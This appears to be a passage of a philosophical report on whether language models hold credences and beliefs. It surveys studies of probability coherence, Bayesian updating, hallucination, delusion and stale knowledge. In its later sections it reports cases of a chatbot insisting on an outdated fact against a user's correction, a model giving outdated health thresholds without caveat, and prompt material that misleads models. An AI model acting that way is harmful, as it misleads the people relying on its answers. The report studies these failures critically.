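In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They gave it 160 short texts, each of which fitted exactly one of three labels. For each label they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was incorrect, which made 480 pairs of questions. The probabilities of "yes" in each pair should sum to 1. When they calculated these from the model's token probabilities for "yes" and "no", much as the Minimal Assent Connection prescribes, the sums differed from 1 by 0.293 on average.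 In 196 pairs the model favoured "no" for both questions. For the label "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from another, it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the label being correct and only 0.42 to its being incorrect.

When Li and colleagues asked the same model to state its probabilities, the average miss fell to 0.122. Pairs of token probabilities tended to sum to less than 1, and pairs of stated probabilities to slightly more. The two measures therefore can't both give the model's credences, and some of the incoherence comes from how they were measured. The stated probabilities were also crude, since 70 per cent of them were 0.95 or 0.05. Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, had a smaller average miss of 0.064. But when Li and colleagues asked it about the three labels separately, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average.

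Andrews and Sarkar used the sure-loss argument to measure incoherence, by calculating the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from a model's probabilities. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, instead of their sum, 0.7833. Spreading a stake of 1 equally over three bets guaranteed a profit of about 0.011. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

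Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the user mentioned drinking coffee or said their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Some added remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold, and the largest increases came when the user expressed optimism or a gut feeling about the probability. But the incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 ranges in a single query, so the model could produce a coherent set of numbers but didn't use one when it answered the questions separately.

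Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a law that connects a direct judgement with judgements about the possible explanations of the evidence:

*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*z*) × *P*(*X* | *z*)

Here *z* ranges over the possible explanations, and *P*(*X* | *z*) is the probability of *X* if *z* is true. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. Given the evidence, the probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked the model for each number in a separate call and compared its direct answer with the one its other answers implied.

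The two differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Every model was almost perfectly coherent on the simpler items that supplied all the numbers, but those items test arithmetic as much as credence. The items that described the evidence in words such as "usually" are more informative, because the models had to come up with their own numbers. Errors on these items were generally larger, particularly when a claim had several parts.

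Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to see whether conflicts between answers came from changes in wording or persisted across all three. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent on average, but most of GLM's incoherence came from answers changing with the wording, whereas much of Gemini's persisted across all three. Within each of the seven models, more incoherent answers tended to be further from the truth.

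### Tests of updating

Bayes' rule is a formula for how credences should change with new evidence. If someone has a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis and learns something four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, they should raise their credence to 0.8. If they learn something irrelevant to the hypothesis, their credence should stay at 0.5.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence, and used all three measures of credence. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 0.925 without evidence, 0.986 with a supporting passage, 0.875 with a conflicting one, and 0.861 with an irrelevant one, which should have had no effect. These figures measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and the answer could change with the evidence, so they do not reliably show how its credence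 in a single proposition changed.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers before and after they receive a suggested answer. Under Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the original probability has a weight of 1 in calculating the new one. On arithmetic problems, the nine models gave it weights between 0.20 and 0.65. A weight of 0.5 reduces the ratio between two answers' probabilities from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, even if the suggestion favoured neither. The weight was larger, meaning the models kept more of their original view, when the suggestion came from a user than when the same value came from a tool.

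Models do much better when they can reason in writing or run code. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify fictional proteins from the results of successive experiments. Because the proteins were fictional, no model could have memorised the answers, and the researchers could calculate what Bayes' rule required. Models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. With code, they also closely approximated answers that no formula gives.

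Hofweber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Bayes' rule did not yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for one. What counts as evidence is clearer for an agent that runs an experiment and reads the result. But a model that writes a program to apply Bayes' rule shows only that it can work out what its credence should be. The program's output looks like a credence in Keeling and Street's sense only if it guides what the model does next. Filbry and colleagues address this by also having models choose the next experiment, since poor updating should lead to poor choices.

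### No belief or irrational belief

A sceptic could take the worst of these results as evidence that models have no degrees of belief to measure. If a remark about a phone battery changes a model's forecasts about a stock, perhaps the model has no credence about the stock and only produces a number that suits the text.

The obvious reply is that people are incoherent too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a description of a woman called Linda that fitted the stereotype of a feminist. They consistently judged it more probable that she was a feminist and a bank teller than that she was a bank teller, though the first can't be more probable than the second. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* is a comic dialogue on a statistics blog in which a speaker's audience won't let her use the word "beliefs" for language models. She points out that people's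 probabilities often break the axioms too, and that what people report depends on how researchers ask.

People are less coherent than models on some tests. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used a survey in which Americans had judged the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in various states before the 2020 election. GPT-5 made the same judgements using the profiles of 553 participants. The human judgements often broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, while GPT-5's almost never did. GPT-5 sometimes rated a combination of two events as more probable than one of them. Some people rated a combination as more probable than either event, which GPT-5 never did. GPT-5's training data included the election result, which may have made consistency easier. Even so, if GPT-5's level of incoherence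 ruled out belief, the people in the survey would not have had beliefs about the election either.

This reply, like the comparison with children who contradict themselves, shows only that something can be incoherent and still have beliefs. We have other grounds for attributing beliefs to people, and the sceptic doubts that we have similar grounds for models.

The kind of incoherence matters more than the amount. Potash considers incoherence that persists under every wording worse than wavering, because asking again doesn't remove it. But persistent incoherence seems to be better evidence than wavering that a model has credences at all. An irrational believer has stable attitudes that conflict, and such attitudes would produce answers that conflict in the same way under every wording. Answers that change whenever the wording does suggest that there may be no stable attitude. Persistent incoherence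 doesn't prove that a model has credences, though, since a habit of answering "no" too often would also persist.

It also matters whether the conflicting answers belong to one believer. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews recommends testing coherence within a single role, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles. Chalmers's view that each conversation has its own quasi-beliefs raises the same problem for separate sessions. On that view, 14 forecasts from 14 sessions are more like the opinions of 14 forecasters, and a group can be incoherent even if each member is rational. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect coherence within a single query fits this interpretation, but it also fits the sceptical interpretation that the model just makes the numbers in its answer add up.

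Hofweber and colleagues add that a model's incoherent answers may come from contradictory training data rather than from a failure of rationality. To separate these explanations, some of them trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence they controlled. The model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text. This suggests that ordinary models learn some of their incoherence from their training data, which would not show that they lack beliefs and would not clearly be a fault in how they reason.

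Coherence is poor evidence of belief. Li and colleagues note that a system could pass all their tests by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3, regardless of the text. The accuracy of a model's answers and their effect on its behaviour are better evidence that it has degrees of belief.

A model may also believe something outright without having a precise credence in it. Most people who believe that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia could not say whether their credence is 0.97 or 0.99, and there may be no fact about which it is. If a model's measured credence varies within that range as the wording changes, that is no reason to deny that it has the belief. But when Qwen3.8-27B favours "no" for both a statement and its negation, its answers give no reason to say that it believes either one.

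## Whether a model's errors are false beliefs, delusions or guesses

Some errors language models make are so strange that it is hard to imagine anyone believing them. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter collected examples by asking GPT-3 absurd questions, and Cappelen and Dever tried a version of one on ChatGPT 3.5. When they asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, the model answered that Dave Yeates had set it in 1975 by walking from a beach near Dover to Calais at low tide, in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. They then asked whether it was possible to cross the Channel on foot, and the model answered no, because the Channel was too wide and too deep.

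Hofstadter called GPT-3's answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. Cappelen and Dever set out the argument behind this complaint, which concerns belief in the ordinary sense as well as understanding and knowledge:

1. Genuine beliefs are to some degree consistent, coherent and responsive to reality.
2. Language models frequently produce outputs that are none of these things.
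3. Therefore language models do not have genuine beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever reply, as they do about models' unstable answers, that people would fail the same test. For most of history, people were completely wrong about how the natural world works, yet they had beliefs about it. Some kinds of irrationality even require beliefs, such as confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

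A sceptic can reply that people don't make errors like these. Someone who names St. Louis as the capital of Missouri has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who names the Andromeda galaxy has probably not understood the question. The story about Dave Yeates looks more like the Andromeda answer. Cappelen and Dever respond that a bizarre answer is less of a problem once we can explain it. Someone who answers "Only on Tuesdays" when asked for the capital of Missouri may have thought the question was about their yoga class.

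Their explanation for the Dave Yeates answer is that the question presupposed that someone had walked across the Channel, so no direct answer could be true. A model with a strong tendency to do what users ask might produce nonsense rather than reject the question. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* supports this explanation, reporting that GPT-3 could reject nonsensical questions when the prompt allowed it to. Hofstadter later changed his view of these systems, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* records.

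On this explanation, the model can still have other beliefs, but it never believed its story about Dave Yeates. If it produced the story only because an answer needed a name and a time, the story was closer to a bluff than to a false belief. The model's next answer suggests that it had accurate information about the Channel all along. The argument from hallucination therefore fails to show that models have no beliefs, because a model can bluff about one subject and have beliefs about others. But the argument does give a good reason not to assume that every fluent sentence expresses a belief.

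### Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation and guessing

The various names proposed for a model's false outputs carry different assumptions about belief. The usual one is "hallucination", which in psychology refers to perception. Hilarius Bookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, quotes William James, who described a hallucination as a sensation just like a real one except that its object isn't there. A model that answers a question from its weights has no such sensation. Calling an output a hallucination also doesn't settle whether the model believes it, since a person can hallucinate a dagger and know it isn't there.

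In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) reject both "hallucinating" and "lying" as descriptions of ChatGPT's false statements. They take hallucinating to mean innocently passing on falsehoods because of misleading input, and lying to mean stating falsehoods deliberately. They prefer "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether a statement is true. They distinguish two kinds. Soft bullshit requires only this indifference, so something with no mind could produce it. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, and therefore an intention.

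A human bullshitter usually has plenty of beliefs, perhaps including a correct one about the subject, but doesn't consult them. Hicks and colleagues make a stronger claim about language models, that they cannot be concerned with truth. If so, the correct answer "Ulaanbaatar" is as much bullshit as an invented birthday, because a statement made with indifference to truth can still be true. Calling the errors bullshit therefore can't explain what is wrong with them in particular. It also depends on the disputed claim that training for accuracy cannot make truth one of a model's aims.

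Bookbinder objects that pure bullshit would be like reading out random sentences from the books in a library, whereas a model's errors fill gaps in a way that fits everything around them. He prefers "confabulation", a term for what some people with severe amnesia do. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten also favours this word, and quotes Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who define it as "honest lying". The patient says plainly false things without knowing they are false.

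One of Bookbinder's examples is William Thompson, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Within moments, Thompson took Sacks for a customer at his delicatessen, an old friend, a butcher and a mechanic, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Kalai. On Sacks's account, Thompson was completely sincere each time. "Confabulation" therefore implies that the speaker briefly believes what they say, and sceptics deny that language models do. Sacks may have embellished the case, as another reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes a report that Sacks privately called the book containing it "fairy tales".

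According to *Worth Reading* (2026), Alexander calls these errors "shameless guesses" because training rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones. A guess need not involve a belief in the answer. A quiz show contestant who guesses a date may give it a credence of only 1/365. But the contestant does have other beliefs, such as that they don't know the date. If "guess" is meant literally, a model should have something similar, and researchers can look for it inside the network.

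### Whether human delusions are beliefs

Bookbinder also considers "delusion", which James defined as a false opinion about a matter of fact. One of his readers replied that models have no opinions, so they can't have delusions. Both assume that a delusion is a belief. Most psychologists and psychiatrists agree, but some philosophers don't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) gives examples such as the Capgras delusion, in which someone thinks an impostor has replaced their spouse or relative, and the Cotard delusion, in which someone thinks they are dead. The glossary of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines a delusion as a false belief that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary. Elsewhere, the current edition doesn't require the belief to be false and describes delusions as fixed beliefs that conflicting evidence doesn't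 change. Leaving out falsity seems right, because a man's belief that his wife is unfaithful can be a delusion even if she is unfaithful.

Some philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs because beliefs normally fit with a person's other beliefs, respond to evidence and guide action, and delusions can fail to do any of these. In a single interview, one woman said that her husband had died four years earlier and that he was a patient in the same hospital as her. People with the Capgras delusion may worry about their missing spouse and yet flirt with the supposed impostor. Gregory Currie concludes that delusions are imaginings that people mistake for beliefs. Germán Berrios goes further and calls them "empty speech acts" that express nothing.

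Some people, however, act on their delusions even when doing so seriously harms them. A man who thought he had a second head on his shoulders tried to shoot it off and ended up in hospital. People with the Cotard delusion have stopped eating. Lisa Bortolotti defends the view that delusions are beliefs, and she and several other philosophers think its critics set the standard for belief too high. Superstitions and prejudices also resist evidence and conflict with other things people think, yet we call them beliefs. Schwitzgebel takes a middle position. He thinks a delusion matches the pattern of a belief only in part, and that there may be no definite answer as to whether it is one.

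Berrios treats a patient's words much as Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat a language model's outputs, and Bortolotti's reply is close to Cappelen and Dever's. But nobody in the psychiatric debate doubts that the patient has many ordinary beliefs, such as that hospitals have beds. The debate is about whether the delusion is also a belief. With a model, it is also unclear whether it has any beliefs at all, so calling an error a delusion doesn't show that the model believes it.

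### Errors made with high confidence

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychiatric term "delusion" for errors that a model makes with unusually high confidence. It uses "belief" for five measures of confidence: the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, and three ways of asking the model how sure it is. It is doubtful that any of them measures a real credence, as Keeling and Street argued.

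For each measure of confidence, Xu and colleagues calculated the average confidence of a model's correct answers. They counted a wrong answer as a delusion if its confidence was above that average, and as an ordinary hallucination otherwise. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral families on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models the researchers tested, got 24.7 per cent of the TriviaQA questions wrong. Delusions made up 23.4 per cent of these errors when the researchers identified them by token probabilities, 41.9 per cent by agreement among repeated answers, and 71.9 per cent by asking the model whether its answer was true. For Mistral 7B, the share ranged from 17.1 to 92 per cent. Since the researchers applied every measure to the same answers, at least 48 per cent of Qwen2.5-72B's errors were delusions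 on one measure but not on another, and it would be hard to say which of these errors the model firmly believed.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether delusions were harder to correct than other errors:

- When a prompt encouraged models to decline questions they couldn't answer, they declined less often on the questions where they had delusions.
- After the researchers trained models to output "I don't know" in place of both kinds of error, more of the delusions remained.
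- When the researchers asked models to reconsider their answers, the models stuck to delusions more often.

This resembles the fixity of human delusions, but the definition may explain much of it, because a model that gives an answer with high probability, or gives the same answer nearly every time, will tend to repeat it when asked to reconsider. Psychiatrists look for resistance to contrary evidence, and none of the three tests presented the model with evidence against its particular answer.

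Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this. They gave models 20 relevant passages from a knowledge base along with each TriviaQA question. For Llama 3.1 8B, delusions fell from 7.3 to 2.6 per cent of all answers, a drop of about 65 per cent, while other errors fell by about 68 per cent. For Mistral 7B, delusions fell by 72 per cent and other errors by 55 per cent. Answering afresh with the passages at hand is not quite the same as giving up an earlier answer, but the passages reduced these "delusions" about as much as they reduced other errors.

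Model delusions also arise differently from typical human delusions. Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about fictional entities, so that earlier learning could not affect the results. Wrong answers in the training data produced more delusions when they agreed with one another than when they were scattered. Some delusions appeared even when the training data contained no deliberate errors. On average, each of these had 27 other training examples with similar questions and the same answer. When the researchers removed the most similar examples and retrained the model, delusions fell from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of answers. The model seems to have applied an answer that was right for many similar questions to one where it was wrong, which is also how people form ordinary false beliefs.

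A made-up example shows a further problem with the definition. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and its confidence is always exactly right. It gives 600 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 570 are correct, and 400 answers with a confidence of 0.5, of which 200 are correct. The average confidence of its 770 correct answers is

(570 × 0.95 + 200 × 0.5) / 770 ≈ 0.83

The model makes 230 errors, and 30 of them have a confidence of 0.95, which is above this threshold. By Xu and colleagues' definition, those 30 are delusions. But they are not abnormal, because even a well-calibrated model gets 5 per cent of its answers at that confidence wrong. A model could avoid them only by assigning less confidence than its accuracy justifies or by becoming more accurate.

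The threshold also depends on which questions the researchers include. Suppose they add 10,000 easy questions, which the model answers with a confidence of 0.99 and gets right 99 per cent of the time. The threshold rises to about 0.98, so the original 30 errors stop being delusions, although the model's attitude to them hasn't changed. The definition usefully identifies errors that users will find hard to spot from the model's confidence, but it doesn't identify a separate kind of mental state.

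Of the four sample answers, the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is probably closest to what Xu and colleagues have in mind, since many texts make the same mistake. A psychiatrist would not call this belief a delusion even in a person, because the manual's glossary excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture ordinarily accept.

### When a model's own output becomes evidence

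"Delusion" is also used for a different fault. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it, and it agrees that there are tacos, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. The researchers attribute such behaviour to the way a model uses its own earlier output. They use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities in a calculation, and make no claim about the model's mental life.

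They explain the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It therefore learns, correctly, that when the expert opens box 1, the prize is certain to be there.

Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it calculates

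*P*(prize in 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the probability that the expert would choose box 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would choose box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The two ½s are the prior probabilities that the prize is in each box. This calculation is called conditioning on the choice. It leads the model to assign probability 1 to finding the prize, and the result would have been the same if the model had picked box 2.

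The mistake is that the model's choice, unlike the expert's, had nothing to do with where the prize was. It had a probability of ½ of choosing box 1 in either case, so it should have calculated

*P*(prize in 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The word "do" marks the choice as an intervention, meaning that the model made it without the knowledge that guided the expert. The model therefore gets evidence about the prize only from opening a box, not from choosing one.

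Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in this game chose the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that treats its own choices as evidence raises its probability that a machine is the best from 0.2 to 0.6 just by choosing it once, before seeing whether it pays. In two of three simulated runs, such a model settled on a bad machine. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

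The same thing can happen with text. People who write that a village organist was born on 14 March have usually looked it up, so in the training data such a sentence is good evidence about her birthday. If a model picks 14 March at random, its own sentence is no evidence, but the network may process it like a sentence from a reliable source. The model might then treat the date as settled for the rest of the conversation, for example by calling her a Pisces or working out how old she was when she died.

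Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the model has plenty of other information about the matter. That fits ChatGPT's answers about the Channel, where the model still answered correctly a moment after the tale of Dave Yeates. They also describe a way to train the fault out, in which the model makes its own choice and then learns what the expert would have done. But they warn that if a model's guesses end up on the web and in the training data of later models, training will confirm the original errors. The date 14 March could then appear in several apparently independent sources in a later model's training data.

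### Known and unknown names

Whether the date was a guess depends partly on whether the network has an internal signal that the organist is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

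Researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features in the models were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" from a made-up "Turquoise Submarine".

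The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the model answered. When they raised the "unknown" feature, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they raised the "known" feature while asking about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model stopped declining and invented facts about him. On average, though, raising the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger models. The "unknown" feature worked partly by reducing the flow of information from the name to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

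*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features for known names suppress this default. When these features are active by mistake, the model invents an answer.

So these models have and use internal states that bear on what they can and can't recall. This counts against the idea that a model's answers are entirely bullshit, since a bullshitter wouldn't hold back for lack of information. But recognising a name is different from having true information about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model, when tested in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, although the recognition mechanism also worked in Arabic. A signal of ignorance also isn't always about the model's own ignorance. Anthropic's Transformer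 Circuits Thread describes a case in which a feature for "I don't know" became more active when a model played a small child, although the model knew the answer.

It is also unclear whether a model with such a signal knows that it is guessing. The reader of Astral Codex Ten who defended "confabulation" pointed out that brain scans can show a difference between true and false memories even when the person is equally willing to vouch for both, so a difference in the brain doesn't mean that the person can tell them apart. Similarly, when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure that it knew a name it didn't know, it still leaned towards "yes". They also found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It scored 0.73 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance, which is far from a reliable record of what the model didn't know.

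So when a model invents a birthday for the organist, it probably has no belief about the date. If its answers vary as DeepSeek-V3's did, they lack the stable pattern that interpretationists and Schwitzgebel look for. A representationalist would require an internal state that marks one date as true before the model produces it, but a model can draw a random date in the usual format without such a state. "Guess" is the best label, as long as it doesn't imply that the model is aware of guessing.

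The case is a little different if the "known" features are active by mistake, perhaps because the organist shares her name with someone famous. The network then has a mistaken state that affects its answer, but that state is about whether her name is familiar, and the network still has no such state about when she was born. In a person, the mistaken state would be more like the feeling of having met someone before than like a belief about their birthday.

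A model could also give the same wrong date every time, for instance because its training data contained the birthday of another organist with a similar name. If it used that date to answer other questions, such as how old she was in 1990, it would meet the same behavioural conditions as it does for Ulaanbaatar. Anyone who ascribes a belief to the model about Ulaanbaatar should then ascribe a false belief to it here. Even a date that began as a guess can be used to answer later questions in the same conversation. On Chalmers's account, the thread would then quasi-believe that the organist was born on 14 March, although it did not when it produced the date.

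## Judging a belief before and after the truth is known

If a model always gives the same wrong birthday for the village organist and uses it to work out her age, we may say that it has a false belief. But a false belief isn't always a bad one to have. Smith made no mistake in believing that Jones would get the job, although the belief was false. "Belief" here means at least a quasi-belief in Chalmers's sense. Anyone who doubts that models have real beliefs can take the verdicts below to be about how well supported an answer is.

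### Two distinctions with the same names

Philosophers and forecasters both contrast "ex ante" with "ex post" assessment, but they mean different things by it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, considers someone who is still deciding whether to believe a proposition and asks for advice. We might tell them that they are justified in believing it, although they don't believe it yet. Goldman calls this the ex ante use of "justified". The ex post use applies to a belief that someone already has. He defines the first in terms of the second:

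A person is ex ante justified in believing *p* at time *t* if and only if they have available a reliable belief-forming operation that, if they applied it to their total cognitive state at *t*, would almost immediately give them an ex post justified belief that *p*.

Ingrid ignores her excellent evidence about the neighbourhood and relies on the black cat, so she is justified ex ante but not ex post. Goldman notes that his distinction resembles Roderick Firth's between propositional and doxastic warrant. The rest of this report uses the terms propositional and doxastic justification.

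Neither of these depends on whether anyone has found out the truth, but the distinction forecasters draw does. For forecasters, an ex ante assessment judges a belief by the evidence available when it was formed, and an ex post assessment judges it once the truth is known. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast looks poor ex post, but it may have been the best anyone could have made.

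Support and truth can come apart in both directions:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Well supported** | "Ulaanbaatar", which many texts in the training data repeat | "Anne Hidalgo", from a model whose training data end in January 2026 and whose prompt gives no sign of a later date |
| **Badly supported** | An invented birthday for the organist that happens to be right | An invented birthday for the organist that is wrong |

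The model produced both birthdays in the same way, and one was right only by luck. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a belief or a decision by how it turned out instead of by what supported it. A user with this bias would praise the model for the lucky date and criticise it for naming Hidalgo, although it had much better grounds for naming Hidalgo.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence when we can't see how an answer came about. Suppose half of a model's birthday answers come from dates it has retained, which are right 99 per cent of the time, and it invents the other half, which are right one time in 365. The share of its wrong answers that it invented is

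(½ × 364/365) / (½ × 364/365 + ½ × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

If we know only that an answer was wrong, we can conclude that it probably had no support. But once we know where the answer came from, learning that it was wrong doesn't help us judge any further how well supported it was.

Researchers who score forecasts face the same difficulty. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), a model read headlines suggesting that a rise in tariffs to 150 per cent was "likely", and wrongly predicted the rise with a confidence of 0.65. The study classes this as giving too much weight to rumours. That may well be right, but one failure can't show it, because a forecaster who is right to have a confidence of 0.65 will still be wrong 35 per cent of the time. The study also found that its news searches sometimes returned articles published after the date of the forecast, some of which gave away the answer. A forecast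 made with such an article tells us little about how well the model judged the evidence available at the time.

### What evidence a model has, and when

A language model can get evidence at different times. Its training data stop at a cutoff, its prompt arrives with the conversation, and the results of its tools, such as searches, arrive partway through a task. An answer that the evidence supported at one step may therefore lose that support a few seconds later.

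The training data are the hardest of these to assess, because a network can't reread them. We could count every text a model was trained on as its evidence, or only what it can still draw on. If we count every text, the obituary supports the right date for the organist even if the network retained nothing of it. Goldman's definition fits the narrower view better, because it depends on what someone could come to believe from their present state. A person who read the obituary years ago and has completely forgotten it can't use it to arrive at the date.

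A model with a search tool could also gather new evidence. Goldman thinks it implausible that people must use every process available to them, since a belief can be justified even if gathering more evidence would change it. He instead has in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies. By this standard, a model's belief isn't unjustified merely because the model didn't search, but it may be unjustified if the model ignores today's date when the prompt contains it.

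Users may reasonably want more than this when the stakes are high. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that based health guidance on outdated thresholds, which were higher and less protective than the current ones, without indicating that they might be out of date. The thresholds may have been well supported when training ended, but a model that gives medical advice should check them or at least mention their age.

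### A belief that goes out of date

Anne Hidalgo has left office, but it is still true that she was mayor of Paris in January 2026. To work out from that fact who is mayor today, a model has to assume something about the current date.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests what year models assume it is by asking about recurring events. A model that names PyeongChang as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. Models trained on sample conversations declined to answer 54 per cent of these questions and hallucinated on only 5 per cent.

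Even if the prompt contains no date, it is unreasonable to assume that no time has passed, because people only use a model after its training data have ended, often more than a year after. In this case the training data also contained specific evidence that the mayor would change. Paris was due to hold municipal elections in March 2026, and Hidalgo had announced in 2024 that she would not stand again. An answer that named her "as of January 2026" and mentioned the election would have been better supported than her name alone. Her name therefore belongs in the top row of the table only if we take the question to be about the time when training ended. If she had left office suddenly, the training data would have contained no sign that she was about to leave.

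Now suppose that the prompt includes a newspaper report that Hidalgo has left office. Let the model's credence that she is still mayor be 0.9 before it reads the report, and let such a report be 100 times as likely if she has left as if she has not. By Bayes' rule, its credence should fall to

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) ≈ 0.08

If the model still answers "Anne Hidalgo", its belief is now unjustified as well as false. The weights and the mayor haven't changed, but the model now has evidence that it didn't have before.

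The belief would be unjustified even if the newspaper had made a rare mistake and Hidalgo were still in office. In a similar example from Goldman, Jones's parents tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that period are false. They have made the story up, but Jones has excellent reason to trust them. He ignores them and keeps believing his memories, which are genuine. Goldman concludes that these beliefs are unjustified, because Jones would have given them up if he had used his evidence properly.

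In *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a user describes an exchange from April 2026 that resembles the Hidalgo case. ChatGPT told the user that Eric Adams was the mayor of New York. When the user replied that Mamdani had been sworn in on 1 January, ChatGPT repeated that this was wrong. A user's word is weaker evidence than a newspaper report, but people are seldom mistaken about who runs their city, and ChatGPT had no recent evidence against the claim.

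However, models don't always stick to what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies of what happens when a passage in the prompt contradicts what a model has learned. In one, researchers swapped one name in the passage for another, and models kept their original answer 47 per cent of the time. In the other, the passages were fluent texts that supported a different answer, and models followed them 96 per cent of the time. The paper attributes this gap to the quality of the evidence. But a fluent passage can be false, and a model that follows it may then be wrong. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, plausible but conflicting material in the prompt reduced its accuracy from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent.

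The passage may also be older than the training data. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns cases in which an outdated document overrides an answer the model would otherwise have got right. So deferring to the prompt isn't enough to justify a model's belief. The model also has to take account of how trustworthy and how old the text is.

Sometimes the conflict is within the weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies models that have learned both an old fact and the current one but give the old one. Such a model has propositional justification for the current answer, but its response looks the same as that of a model that never learned of the change. Elbadry and colleagues distinguish "stale recall" from confabulation. A stale answer was at least true once, so a user who knows the model's cutoff can still learn something from it.

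### Assistants that denied the date or the news

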